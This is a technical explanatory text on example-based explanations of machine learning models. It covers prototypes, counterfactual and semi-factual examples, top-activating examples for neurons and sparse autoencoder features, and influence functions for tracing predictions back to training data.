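If the similarity score falls from 3.0 to 1.0 after the hue change but only to 2.8 after the warping, the model responds mainly to colour in that patch and hardly to shape.

To describe a prototype in general, they average these differences over all the training photographs, weighting each by its original similarity to the prototype. Without the weights, the many photographs that don't contain the feature would pull every importance score towards zero.

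Some of the results contradict what a person would assume. One prototype shows webbed feet, but hue mattered far more than shape, and the best matches from other species had red feet. For a prototype showing a red eye, hue mattered little, and the best matches from other species were birds with dark and light stripes around the eye. A third prototype, from a spotted catbird, is green, but it matched a patch of a different colour because both had a dotted pattern.

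The check against high-scoring photographs is the best evidence for the method, since nobody knows the model's true reasons and asking people would only show what people see, but it covers only a few selected cases. Nauta and colleagues also compared importances calculated from training and test photographs, and they cite very small p-values as confirmation that the two do not differ. A small p-value normally indicates a difference, so these results don't support their claim. The five alterations also overlap. For example, smoothing a bird's texture can blur its outline.

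The same procedure works for any pair of images with a similarity score, including a photograph and its nearest neighbour in embedding space. It explains why the model treats two images as alike, but the user still has to establish that this likeness determined the output.

### Counterfactual and semi-factual examples

Contrasting examples show how close the decision was, which similar examples leave out. For a model f and an input x, Poché and colleagues define them as follows:

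counterfactual(x) = the x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x) that has the smallest distance to x

semi-factual(x) = the x′ with f(x′) = f(x) that has the largest distance to x

If the search covers only real instances, the counterfactual is what researchers in case-based reasoning have long called the *nearest unlike neighbour*.

The definition of a semi-factual, taken literally, can produce a useless example. With the data 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 20 and a model that outputs "yes" above 5, the counterfactual for the input 11 is 2. The farthest value with the same output is 20, but "even if the value were 20, the answer would still be yes" gives the reader no information about the boundary, because moving from 11 to 20 leads away from the boundary.

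*"Even if" Explanations*, a 2023 survey of semi-factuals by Aryal and Keane, describes a 2006 remedy by Cummins and Bridge. Cummins and Bridge's program first finds the counterfactual, then looks at the instances with the same output as the input and picks the one most similar to the counterfactual. In this example, it picks 10. A stricter version also requires the semi-factual to be more similar to the input than the counterfactual is, which is true of 10.

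The output is "yes" at 10 and "no" at 2, so the decision boundary must lie somewhere between them. Without data in that gap, the interval, which is 8 wide, can't get narrower.

A counterfactual and a semi-factual also don't show that the output changes only once between them. Suppose the model outputs "yes" between 4 and 6, "no" from 6 to 9, and "yes" again above 9. The outputs at 2 and 10 are the same as before, but the line between them crosses the boundary three times. With two possible outputs, the number of crossings between a counterfactual and a semi-factual is always odd, so there is at least one, but there may be more.

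The model's prediction changes an even number of times between the input and a semi-factual, usually zero but sometimes two. An applicant who hears "even if you doubled your income, we would still refuse" will assume that a 50% rise wouldn't help either, and with a complicated model that could be false. For tabular data, running the model at, say, twenty points between the two cases would reveal all but the narrowest exceptions. This doesn't work for photographs, because a blend of two pictures is unlike anything the network saw in training, so its output means little.

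When data has many features, the decision boundary is a surface, and an instance paired with its counterfactual shows only one point on it. A customer who could get the loan either by repaying debts or by asking for less needs at least two counterfactuals to see both options.

### What makes a semi-factual convincing

Semi-factuals began as a way to strengthen similar examples. Aryal and Keane recount work by Doyle and colleagues on deciding whether to discharge patients. If a doctor proposes to discharge a patient with a moderate temperature, an earlier patient with a much higher temperature who went home safely is a better argument for discharge than one with the same temperature. In user tests, cases chosen this way did better than the three nearest neighbours. However, the researchers had to set by hand how convincing each difference was, and had to revise those values halfway through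 one test. Two versions of Cummins and Bridge's method needed no such values, and people judged their semi-factuals about as good.

The choice between "if only" and "even if" also affects what people conclude about causes. Aryal and Keane describe an experiment by McCloy and Byrne about a man named Philip, who has an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. People saw his choice of dessert as more of a cause when they read that he would have been fine if he had chosen something else, and as less of one when they read that he would have reacted even to a banana split.

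A bank could explain a loan refusal with a counterfactual, such as "If you had asked for a shorter term, we would have approved the loan", or a semi-factual, such as "Even if you had doubled your income, we would have refused it". Both can be true of the same refusal, but the counterfactual gives the applicant something to change, while the semi-factual makes the refusal seem inevitable. Aryal and Keane note that semi-factuals discourage people from questioning an outcome, so a bank could use them to its advantage. An applicant who wants to know how to get the loan should therefore get a counterfactual.

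### Real or generated counterfactuals

Keane and Smyth illustrate good and bad counterfactuals with an app that predicts whether someone is over the drink-drive limit:

| | Person | Good counterfactual | Bad counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 80 kg | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Drinking time | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Sex | male | male | female |
| Stomach | empty | empty | full |
| Units of alcohol | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
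| Prediction | over | under | under |

The good counterfactual isolates the effect of time. The bad one is also a real case, but it differs from the input in four features, so nobody could tell which of them mattered. Keane and Smyth therefore count a counterfactual as good if it differs from the input in at most two features. The exact limit is debatable, and Keane and colleagues later cited tests in which people preferred two or three differences.

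To find out how common good contrasting examples are, Keane and Smyth took 20 standard datasets and compared every pair of instances from different classes. In 19 of the datasets, fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in two features or fewer. In a set of German credit records with 20 features, almost every pair differed in more than four.

These figures somewhat overstate the problem. The comparison required exact matches, so incomes of $50,000 and $50,001 counted as different. An applicant also needs only one good counterfactual, even if the proportion of good pairs is low. In the drink-driving data, 1.5% of the 19 million pairs were good, an average of about 61 good counterfactuals per person. The paper's second experiment, on five datasets, is more relevant because it counted values within 1–2% of each other as equal. Only about 11% of instances had a good counterfactual, which is still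 too few for real counterfactuals to be the only method for most tabular datasets.

The obvious alternative is to generate one. A widely used formula, which Keane and Smyth take from Wachter and colleagues, looks for the x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − desired output)² + distance(x, x′)

The first term is large until the output reaches the desired value, the second keeps x′ close to the input, and λ sets the balance between them. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) extends counterfactuals to nearest-neighbour classifiers, because the neighbours can be hard to interpret. In its example, the classifier correctly recognises a handwritten 4, and the counterfactual is the closest image it would classify as a 9.

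Generated instances can be close and differ in few features, but the formula does not ensure that they are realistic. They may involve an income of $1 million or a change of sex. For photographs, the nearest image with a different output often has changes too small to see, which cause the network to make an error but explain nothing to a person. Poché and colleagues add that programs for generating realistic images are themselves large neural networks, so one model is then used to explain another.

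Keane and Smyth's own method combines the two approaches. Suppose the bank refused an applicant with an income of $31,000, debts of $9,500 and six years in her job.

1. The program looks through the records for pairs of customers with different outcomes who differ in at most two features, and picks the pair whose refused member most resembles the applicant. Say those two differ only in their debts, of $9,000 and $4,000.
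2. It copies the applicant's record and replaces her debts with the accepted customer's $4,000.
3. It runs the model on the new record. If the output is "accept", this is the counterfactual.
4. If not, it tries the debts of other accepted customers, starting with those most similar to the applicant, until the output changes.

Reusing pairs in this way raised the share of instances with a good counterfactual from about 11% to just over 40%, and the last step raised it to just under 94%. Every value comes from a real customer, but the combination may not, and it can even be impossible, as when "20 years in job" is transferred to an applicant aged 22. The method also doesn't check whether the applicant can make the change. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021) points out that real counterfactuals have the same weakness.

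For a table with a few familiar columns, a generated or adapted counterfactual is usually better, provided that someone checks it for impossible combinations and labels it as hypothetical. For photographs and text, a real instance is safer because the reader can recognise it, even though it will differ from the case being explained in many ways.

### Adjusting examples as a valuer does

Property valuers also face the problem that even the most similar examples can be too different. They estimate the price of a house from recent sales of similar houses, called comparables, and adjust each sale price for the differences between the houses. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to explain a model's price predictions.

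In an example from their interface, one comparable sold for $600,000. Reducing its living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet, to match the house in question, lowers the price by $76,800. Improving its condition from 3 to 4 adds $2,800, and moving it from 2.39 to 2.34 miles from downtown adds $44,800. In thousands of dollars:

600 − 76.8 + 2.8 + 44.8 = 570.8

A second comparable comes to $662,300 after its own adjustments. Weighting the two by their similarity to the house (46% and 54%) gives an estimate of about $620,200.

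A model's predictions rarely follow a straight line, so Zhang and colleagues trace a path from the comparable to the house in several short steps, rather than using a fixed rate per square foot as a valuer might. They fit the path to the model's predictions along the way. Penalties discourage the path from changing many features in one step, changing the same feature twice, reversing direction or taking steps of very uneven size. Most of the penalties make the path easier to read but somewhat less accurate.

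A reader can object to a specific step, such as $44,800 for moving a house 80 metres, and can also check the steps against the model. The model predicts $554,400 for the first comparable and $504,600 for the house, a drop of $49,800, but the adjustments add up to a drop of only $29,200. Because the calculation starts from actual sale prices, its result is $115,600 above the model's prediction. In this example, the explanation is better described as a separate estimate of the price than as an account of the model's output. Across the simulations on house prices, however, the traced adjustments followed the model more closely than unadjusted comparables, a linear regression or straight-line adjustments.

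Zhang and colleagues tested the four versions on 330 people, who estimated house prices or salaries by giving a range they were 90% sure of. People with traced adjustments made smaller errors (p < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges (p = 0.0008) than the others, who did about equally well. Two comparables were better than one, but errors rose again between three and four.

This is good evidence that the display helps people estimate prices, but weaker evidence that they understood the model, because they had to estimate the true value and those who saw traced adjustments could copy better estimates from the screen. One participant in an earlier round of interviews described doing roughly that, checking that the adjustments went in a sensible direction and then following the price given. Five property professionals also tried the system. They liked changing one feature at a time, as they do in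 their own work, but one warned that the intermediate houses on a path have no market price and could add uncertainty.

### Examples for and against

So far, the contrast has come from the model's output on each example. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, use the example's label together with its estimated influence, which is positive if training on the example helped the prediction and negative if it worked against it. This gives four groups:

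| | Same label as the prediction | Different label |
|---|---|---|
| Positive influence | Support | Support by contrast |
| Negative influence | Oppose by contrast | Oppose |

AIDE shows the user both kinds of support for a prediction that looks correct, support and opposition for an ambiguous one, and all four groups for a wrong one. Within each group, it favours examples that have a strong influence, are close to the input and differ from one another. For one spam prediction, selecting by influence alone returned four nearly identical messages.

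To test whether AIDE finds the real reasons, Nematov and colleagues planted rules in a collection of text messages. For example, they added 110 messages in French and labelled 88 of them as spam and 22 as ordinary. When a trained model then classifies a French message, a correct explanation should consist of French spam as support and ordinary French messages as opposition. These are the shares of the examples shown that met this standard:

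| Planted rule | AIDE: support | AIDE: oppose | Influence alone: support | Influence alone: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French messages are spam | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Short messages with a question mark are spam | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Messages with four digits in a row are ordinary | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

AIDE's advantage is large only for support under the second rule. The comparison includes three other methods for estimating the effect of training data but omits the simplest alternative, showing the nearest messages with each label. The nearest neighbours of a French message are probably French too, so this method might have scored well without estimating influence.

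In a separate survey, all 33 people said the contrast between groups helped. They saw no other method, so their answers can't show whether AIDE is better than a plain list of neighbours.

The four groups look most useful for investigating errors. In one case, a model classified a photograph of a fish as a dog. The supporting and opposing pictures all included people, while the supporting pictures of fish did not. Nematov and colleagues inferred that the model associated people with dogs, and they found other photographs of fish with people that it had also misclassified. These errors fit that explanation, but the model presumably misclassified some fish without people too. A better test would be to compare the error rates for fish photographs with and without people, or to paint the person out of the picture and run the model again.

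## Explaining a part of a network by the inputs that activate it most

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use examples to work out what a single component responds to. The component is often a *neuron*, which produces one number, its *activation*, for each input. The researcher runs a large dataset through the network, records the neuron's activation for every instance, and looks at the ten or so instances with the highest activations. If they all show dogs' faces, the researcher labels the neuron "dog faces". This method requires access to the network's internals.

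A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers instead study a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). They train this second network to rebuild the first network's activations from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given input. Each position in that list is an *SAE feature*, which is usually easier to interpret than a neuron. SAE features are different from the features of an instance, such as age or income.

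An SAE can have millions of features, so language models usually write the labels. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the standard procedure. One language model reads the examples and writes a description, and another tries to predict activations on new text from that description alone.

### The search can only find what the dataset contains

A neuron is one position in a network's embedding. Researchers also study *directions*, which are weighted combinations v of all the positions. In a dataset D, the top instance for a direction is

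the x in D with the largest v · h(x)

where h(x) is the embedding of x, and the dot means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results. For a single neuron, v is 1 in one position and 0 in all the others. The ranking depends on the model, which supplies h, but the candidates come from D.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much the choice of D matters. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model whose final layer has 768 neurons. The sentences came from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, two selections from Wikipedia, and online novels. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia datasets, the top sentences began with a date and described historical events. In the novels, the top sentences described people taking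 things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

To find out how common this was, annotators looked for shared properties in sets of ten sentences. They knew which dataset each set came from, but not whether it was a top ten or a random sample. Two people examined each set.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
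| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four datasets, though the 25 sets cover all four datasets, so this average may be based on as few as eight neurons. The most worrying result is that the top sentences for random directions shared a pattern as often as those for neurons, even though there is no reason to expect a random direction to represent a concept. A clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that neuron to represent anything in particular.

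Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how the embeddings are arranged. Sentences on similar topics lie close together, and each dataset mostly occupies its own region. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and the first was the neuron's activation. If song questions lay near (0.9, 5) and dated sentences near (0.9, −5), both would activate the neuron equally. Each group would look consistent to a reader, but largely because its sentences share the second number, which is unrelated to the neuron. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, from 0.56 per set to 1.6.

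Some directions have a meaning that carries over between datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each dataset into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets, though that is still far more than chance would produce across all four.

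They recommend searching several datasets. Keeping the resulting lists separate is better than pooling them, because in 62% of their comparisons between two datasets, the ranges of the top-ten activations did not overlap, so a pooled top ten would have come entirely from one dataset.

### What people can predict from the top images

With images, researchers can create an input instead of searching for one. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the activation of the chosen part of the network. These images don't depend on which photographs a dataset contains. Supporters also hoped the images would isolate what causes a response, since a photograph of a dog's eye nearly always includes the rest of its face.

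In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether natural or synthetic images better help people predict what activates a unit. They used units of Inception V1, a network for classifying photographs. Each unit is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the picture. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The ten participants were right 92% of the time with natural images and 82% with synthetic ones. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

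A second experiment with 23 people varied the number of images. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% for natural images and about 64% for synthetic ones. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy was 91% for natural images and 72% for synthetic ones. People who knew about such networks did no better than people who didn't.

The test photographs were among those in the dataset that activated that part of the network most and least, which may have favoured natural reference images. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That is fair, but it doesn't establish how well people would do with less extreme photographs.

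Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this in a study of 767 units in nine networks. With the most extreme test photographs, people scored about 80% using natural images, and synthetic images were again less helpful. For two of the networks, they then drew the test photographs from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the top. Accuracy fell sharply with natural images and almost to chance with synthetic ones. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than nearly all others, so what people learned from the top images applied to only a tiny part of the unit's range. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports a similar decline from the strongest examples to the weakest for SAE features, although the most interpretable features declined little.

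An earlier follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), tested the claim about causes. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. They were right 60% of the time without reference images, 66% to 67% with natural images and other alternatives, and about 68% with synthetic ones. Synthetic images had no clear advantage even at the task that should have suited them best, and no kind of example helped much.

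### Top instances or the whole range

An invented case shows what a top five can hide. Suppose an SAE feature in a language model has these activations:

| Text | Activation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Où est la gare ? | 9.4 | Top five |
| Je n'ai pas faim. | 9.2 | Top five |
| Il pleut depuis hier. | 9.1 | Top five |
| Nous partons demain. | 8.9 | Top five |
| Merci pour la lettre. | 8.8 | Top five |
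| Elle lit le journal. | 7.0 | Wider sample |
| ¿Dónde está mi libro? | 5.6 | Wider sample |
| Das Fenster ist offen. | 4.1 | Wider sample |
| Dziękuję bardzo. | 2.7 | Wider sample |
| Asante sana. | 1.3 | Wider sample |
| The hotel in Paris was full. | 0 | Near miss |

The top five inputs suggest the label "French". The wider sample also includes Spanish, German, Polish and Swahili, so "any non-English text" is a better description, though French produces the strongest response. The English sentence about Paris rules out "anything to do with France".

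New texts can test the two descriptions. If a tester uses ten texts that activate the feature, four in French and six in other non-English languages, and ten English texts that don't, "French" classifies 4 + 10 = 14 of the 20 correctly, or 70%, and "any non-English text" classifies all 20 correctly. But if the tester chose only the texts that activate the feature most, those ten would probably all be French, and both descriptions would score 100%. And if the dataset contained only English and French, even a sample from the whole range of activations would not reveal the mistake.

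Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found the same problem in real SAE features. They showed a language model 40 short texts per feature and asked it for a description. A second model then used the description to predict which new texts activated the feature, a test they call *detection*. For one feature, the top examples led to a description about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range of activations also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and using them raised detection accuracy from 0.74 to 0.93.

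Sampling the whole range can also fail. For another feature, the top examples were clearly about food, often leftovers, and a description based on them scored 0.89. Given the wider sample, the model wrote a vague description about prepositions, articles and words for quantity, which scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing. Weak activations can be so varied that they hide the main pattern. Over more than 500 features, however, descriptions based only on top examples scored lower on average than those based on the wider sample. They were better at excluding texts that didn't activate the feature, but missed more of those that did.

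Mixing the top examples with examples from across the range of activations is a sensible compromise. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the non-zero activations, and tests the descriptions on separate articles. Using prototypes of the activating texts would also give a more representative sample.

### Near misses

Top examples often have more than one thing in common. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron that responds to cartons but could be labelled "cat", because cats often sit in cartons. A picture of a cat without a carton would be evidence against that label if it left the neuron inactive, while more top images of cats in cartons would not help.

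To find such pictures automatically, Bouanani and colleagues pair each top image with the most similar image whose activation is below the neuron's average. They then prompt a model that can process images to describe what appears in the top images but not in their matches. This produced more specific and more accurate labels. They measure similarity with another network's embeddings, so the method may miss contrasts that this other network doesn't represent.

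Near misses also make tests harder. Paulo and colleagues point out that most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so randomly chosen inactive texts are usually about something else entirely. If a feature responds to "bank" only when it means a riverbank, random texts will seldom contain the word, so the description "the word bank" will pass. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds a second set of inactive texts, which activate a similar feature instead.

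Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, built a whole test out of close comparisons. For each of 1,000 SAE features per dataset, they found five pairs of images that the network represented similarly but that activated the feature very differently. GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that can read images, had to pick the image with the higher activation. These are its accuracies for features of the image network DINOv3, where guessing would give 50%:

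| What the model saw | Birds | Cars | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written description of the top images | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| The top images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| The top images and images with low activations | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |

GPT-5.6-Terra also wrote the descriptions, and it lost some information in putting the images into words. Anyone who publishes a label should therefore publish the examples too. The low-activation images helped most with birds and cars, where the features tend to capture subtle differences.

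Gu and colleagues also changed a feature's activation directly and used a decoder to turn the result back into a picture. Adding these pictures to the other two kinds raised accuracy on birds to 74.8% but lowered it slightly on everyday objects, to 76.2%. The gain on birds is small, but an edited picture can separate properties that always occur together in photographs, such as the colour and texture of a patch of feathers.

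*What is Missing?* (2026) discusses neurons that respond to the absence of something. If a neuron responded to any picture without people, its top images might show landscapes, furniture and food. Someone studying these images would look for something they contain, and might settle on "still scenes". Similar scenes with people in them, which would not activate the neuron, would be much more informative.

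### How accurate the descriptions are

For SAE features of the language model Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues report a median detection score of 0.74, compared with 0.51 for randomly assigned descriptions. The middle half of the features scored between 0.63 and 0.85. Descriptions written by the language models Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as those written by a person. The typical description is informative, but predictions based on it are still wrong for about a quarter of the texts in a test where half activate the feature.

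A description can also sound right but fail to predict what activates a feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examines a feature labelled as web development instructions on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such descriptions. Texts that a language model wrote to fit this label did not activate the feature. It responded instead to code and terms from the Dart programming language, a much narrower category. Testing a description on new texts written to fit it is a good additional check, because it exposes labels that are too broad.

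The score for an individual feature is much less reliable than the average. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the wording of the descriptions and the model that wrote them. For SAE features of the small language model Pythia-160M, average detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. The study also used *simulation*, in which a language model predicts the activation for each word or part of a word, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Average simulation scores ranged from 0.567 to 0.705.

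But when they drew new examples from the same collection, the features that had scored highest the first time were no more likely than others to score highest again on either measure. The draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Anyone relying on a single feature's label should therefore test it on several draws.

Scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to the description. In a test called *fuzzing*, a language model sees texts with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) analysed stored fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, where language models had an average accuracy of 0.838. The software had put an average of 3.6 marks on the inactive texts and 1.9 on the active ones. A rule that was given the number of marks on the inactive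 texts, and classified each text by counting its marks, had an accuracy of 0.969 without using the descriptions.

The language models did not necessarily rely on the marks. When Chen evened out the marks and ran one of the models again, its accuracy changed by only 0.001. But a score is hard to interpret if a rule that ignores the description can score higher. Comparing real descriptions with shuffled ones is more informative. On text without such cues, a commercial model called Jev predicted activations with an average correlation of 0.331 from the real descriptions and 0.013 from shuffled ones.

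Descriptions of ordinary neurons do worse. In 2023, OpenAI published descriptions GPT-4 had written for neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. For 400 of these neurons, Chen calculates an average correlation of 0.160 between GPT-4's predictions and the real activations. Using only each passage's average activation as the prediction would have given 0.288.

Even an accurate description may reveal nothing the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random parameters. In the larger models, descriptions of features from the random copies scored about as well on fuzzing as those from the trained models. The random copies' features mostly responded to one or a few words or word fragments, which are easy to describe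 correctly. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, a sign of more abstract concepts, but the fuzzing scores did not reflect this.

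## Tracing an output to training examples

The direct way to find influential examples is *leave-one-out retraining*, which means removing an instance from the training set, retraining the model on the rest, and seeing what changes. A bank that did this could tell an applicant, "Without this customer in our records, the model would have approved your loan." Similar customers and prototypes can't support that claim, because they don't show how the training data affected the model.

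Retraining a model without each instance in turn takes 50,000 training runs for a training set of 50,000 instances. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a shortcut from robust statistics, the study of how far a few odd data points can distort a result. The shortcut uses a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing each instance.

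### The shortcut, term by term

Training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss, where L(z, θ) measures the model's error on instance z:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now give one instance z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead. Setting ε to −1/n cancels z's share of the average, which is the same as removing it. The new minimum lies at θ + Δ, and the gradient there, written ∇, is zero:

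0 = ∇R(θ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ + Δ)

For a small Δ, each gradient at θ + Δ is roughly the gradient at θ plus the curvature times Δ:

0 ≈ ∇R(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) + [H + ε ∇²L(z, θ)] Δ

H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of R. It describes how sharply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum. ∇R(θ) is zero because the original training ended at a minimum. The shortcut also drops ε ∇²L(z, θ) Δ, which is the product of two small quantities. Solving for Δ and setting ε to −1/n gives

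change in parameters on removing z ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

A training instance has a large influence if the model fits it badly, which makes its gradient large, and if moving the parameters along that gradient raises the loss on the rest of the data only slightly.

Take a model that ignores its input and always predicts the mean of its training data. Its only parameter is the prediction θ, and its loss is ½(θ − x)². Trained on 1, 2, 3 and 10, it predicts 4. The gradient for the value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and H is 1, so the shortcut estimates that removing 10 changes the prediction by

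¼ × 1 × (−6) = −1.5

The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the actual change is −2. The dropped term accounts for the whole difference, because including it makes the curvature 1 − ¼ = ¾, and −1.5 / ¾ = −2.

| Value removed | New prediction | Real change | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 4.67 | +0.67 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 4.33 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| 10 | 2 | −2 | −1.5 |

The shortcut estimates three quarters of the actual change for each value, so it ranks the four values correctly. For a mean of 1,000 values, it would estimate 99.9% of the change. Removing several instances at once increases the error again. Removing both 3 and 10 changes the prediction by −2.5, but the two estimates add up to only −1.25. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds terms for this case, which brought the group estimates closer to the results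 of retraining in linear models.

People usually want to know the effect on one prediction, not on the parameters. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on the new instance gives

change in loss on z_new ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_new, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

A positive result means removing z would make the prediction worse, so z helped. If the new value is 5, the estimate for removing 10 is ¼ × (−1) × (−6) = 1.5. The loss actually rises from 0.5 to 4.5, so the estimate has the right sign but is well under half the true increase.

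A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang avoid writing it out. They approximate H⁻¹ ∇L(z_new, θ) once, using only products of H with vectors, and then compute one dot product per training instance. For a simple linear classifier trained on 55,000 handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining for the 500 most influential images. The correlation between estimates and retraining results was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images for a small network with 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged.

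### When no single removal matters

Even exact retraining can fail to identify the instances that determine an output. Suppose a classifier copies the outcome of the nearest customer in a bank's records. The two nearest records are identical, and both customers defaulted, while the next nearest customer repaid. The classifier predicts a default. Retraining without either one of the two records leaves that prediction unchanged, although removing both would change it to repayment.

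If the bank deletes either of the identical records, the prediction stays the same because the other record remains, so each has an influence of zero. If it deletes both, the prediction changes to "repaid". Every other customer also has an influence of zero, so a leave-one-out explanation of this prediction would not identify any customer as influential.

An influence of zero can mean that an instance is irrelevant, or that something else in the data would have had the same effect. Removing groups of instances can tell these cases apart, but there are usually too many groups to test them all, since 1,000 customers form 499,500 pairs alone. In practice someone has to choose the groups beforehand, such as all records from one branch.

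### Influential examples that look nothing like the input

In the model that predicts the mean, 10 has the most influence on the prediction of 4. The value closest to 4 is 3, which has the least.

Koh and Liang found the same thing with photographs. They trained two classifiers on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish, and chose a picture of a fish that both classified correctly. For the classifier that compared raw pixels, training images far from the picture had almost no influence, nearby fish mostly helped and nearby dogs mostly harmed. For the other, which used the Inception network, both fish and dogs could help or harm. Some of the most helpful training images were dogs that the network represented very differently from the fish. A dog can help because training on it moves the boundary between the two classes.

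That dog would baffle someone who wants to see what the input resembles, and the similarity measures for a single prediction would serve them better. Influence is more useful for finding the cause of an error. In another of Koh and Liang's tests, a model predicted whether diabetic patients would soon return to hospital. The training data covered about 20,000 patients, including 24 children, 3 of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed the records of 20 children who had not returned, so 3 of the remaining 4 were children who had. The model trained on this reduced data misclassified many children in the test data.

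For one of these errors, the four children each had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. The three who had returned pushed the prediction the wrong way, and the fourth pushed it the right way. The model's coefficients would not have exposed the problem, because 14 other features had larger coefficients than the feature marking a child. A search for similar patients might have found the same four children, but it would not have shown how much they contributed to the error.

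Influence also helps find wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of 4,147 emails, then ranked the emails by how much training on each one was estimated to affect the model's loss on it. Checking emails in this order found the flipped labels faster than checking the emails with the highest loss first.

Finding a bad row does not explain how it got there. *PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) links influential instances to a record of every step that prepared the data. A developer can then trace a strange income value back to, for example, a script that filled in missing values.

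### Why influence depends on the model

Leave-one-out retraining is model-agnostic in the sense that it works for any model that someone can retrain, but its results depend on the model. If the model is the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, removing 10 has the largest effect. If it is the median, which is 2.5, all four values have equally large effects, because removing 1 or 2 raises the median to 3 and removing 3 or 10 lowers it to 2.

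The shortcut works for fewer models because it needs gradients and second derivatives. A model that predicts the median minimises the absolute error, whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so H has no inverse. Koh and Liang had a similar problem with a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner, and their estimates greatly overstated the real changes. When they calculated influence with a smoothed version of the loss, the correlation with retraining rose to 0.95.

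Both methods also require the training data, so a bank that bought its model without the training set can't measure influence at all.

### Following the training run

Another approach examines the training run that actually took place. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which adds up how much the loss on a new instance fell each time the model trained on a given example. One step with learning rate η lowers that loss by approximately

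η × ∇L(z_new, θ) · ∇L(z, θ)

Suppose the prediction is 4, the new value is 5, and training takes a step of size 0.1 on the value 10. The prediction moves to 4.6 and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.08, a drop of 0.42. The formula gives 0.1 × (−1) × (−6) = 0.6.

Training runs rarely save the model at every step, so TracIn calculates the dot products only at saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and adds them up. The exact version also assumes that the model trains on one instance at a time with the simplest form of gradient descent. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls this assumption unrealistic. However, TracIn needs no Hessian, and unlike retraining, it gives credit to both of two identical training records even if removing either one would change nothing.

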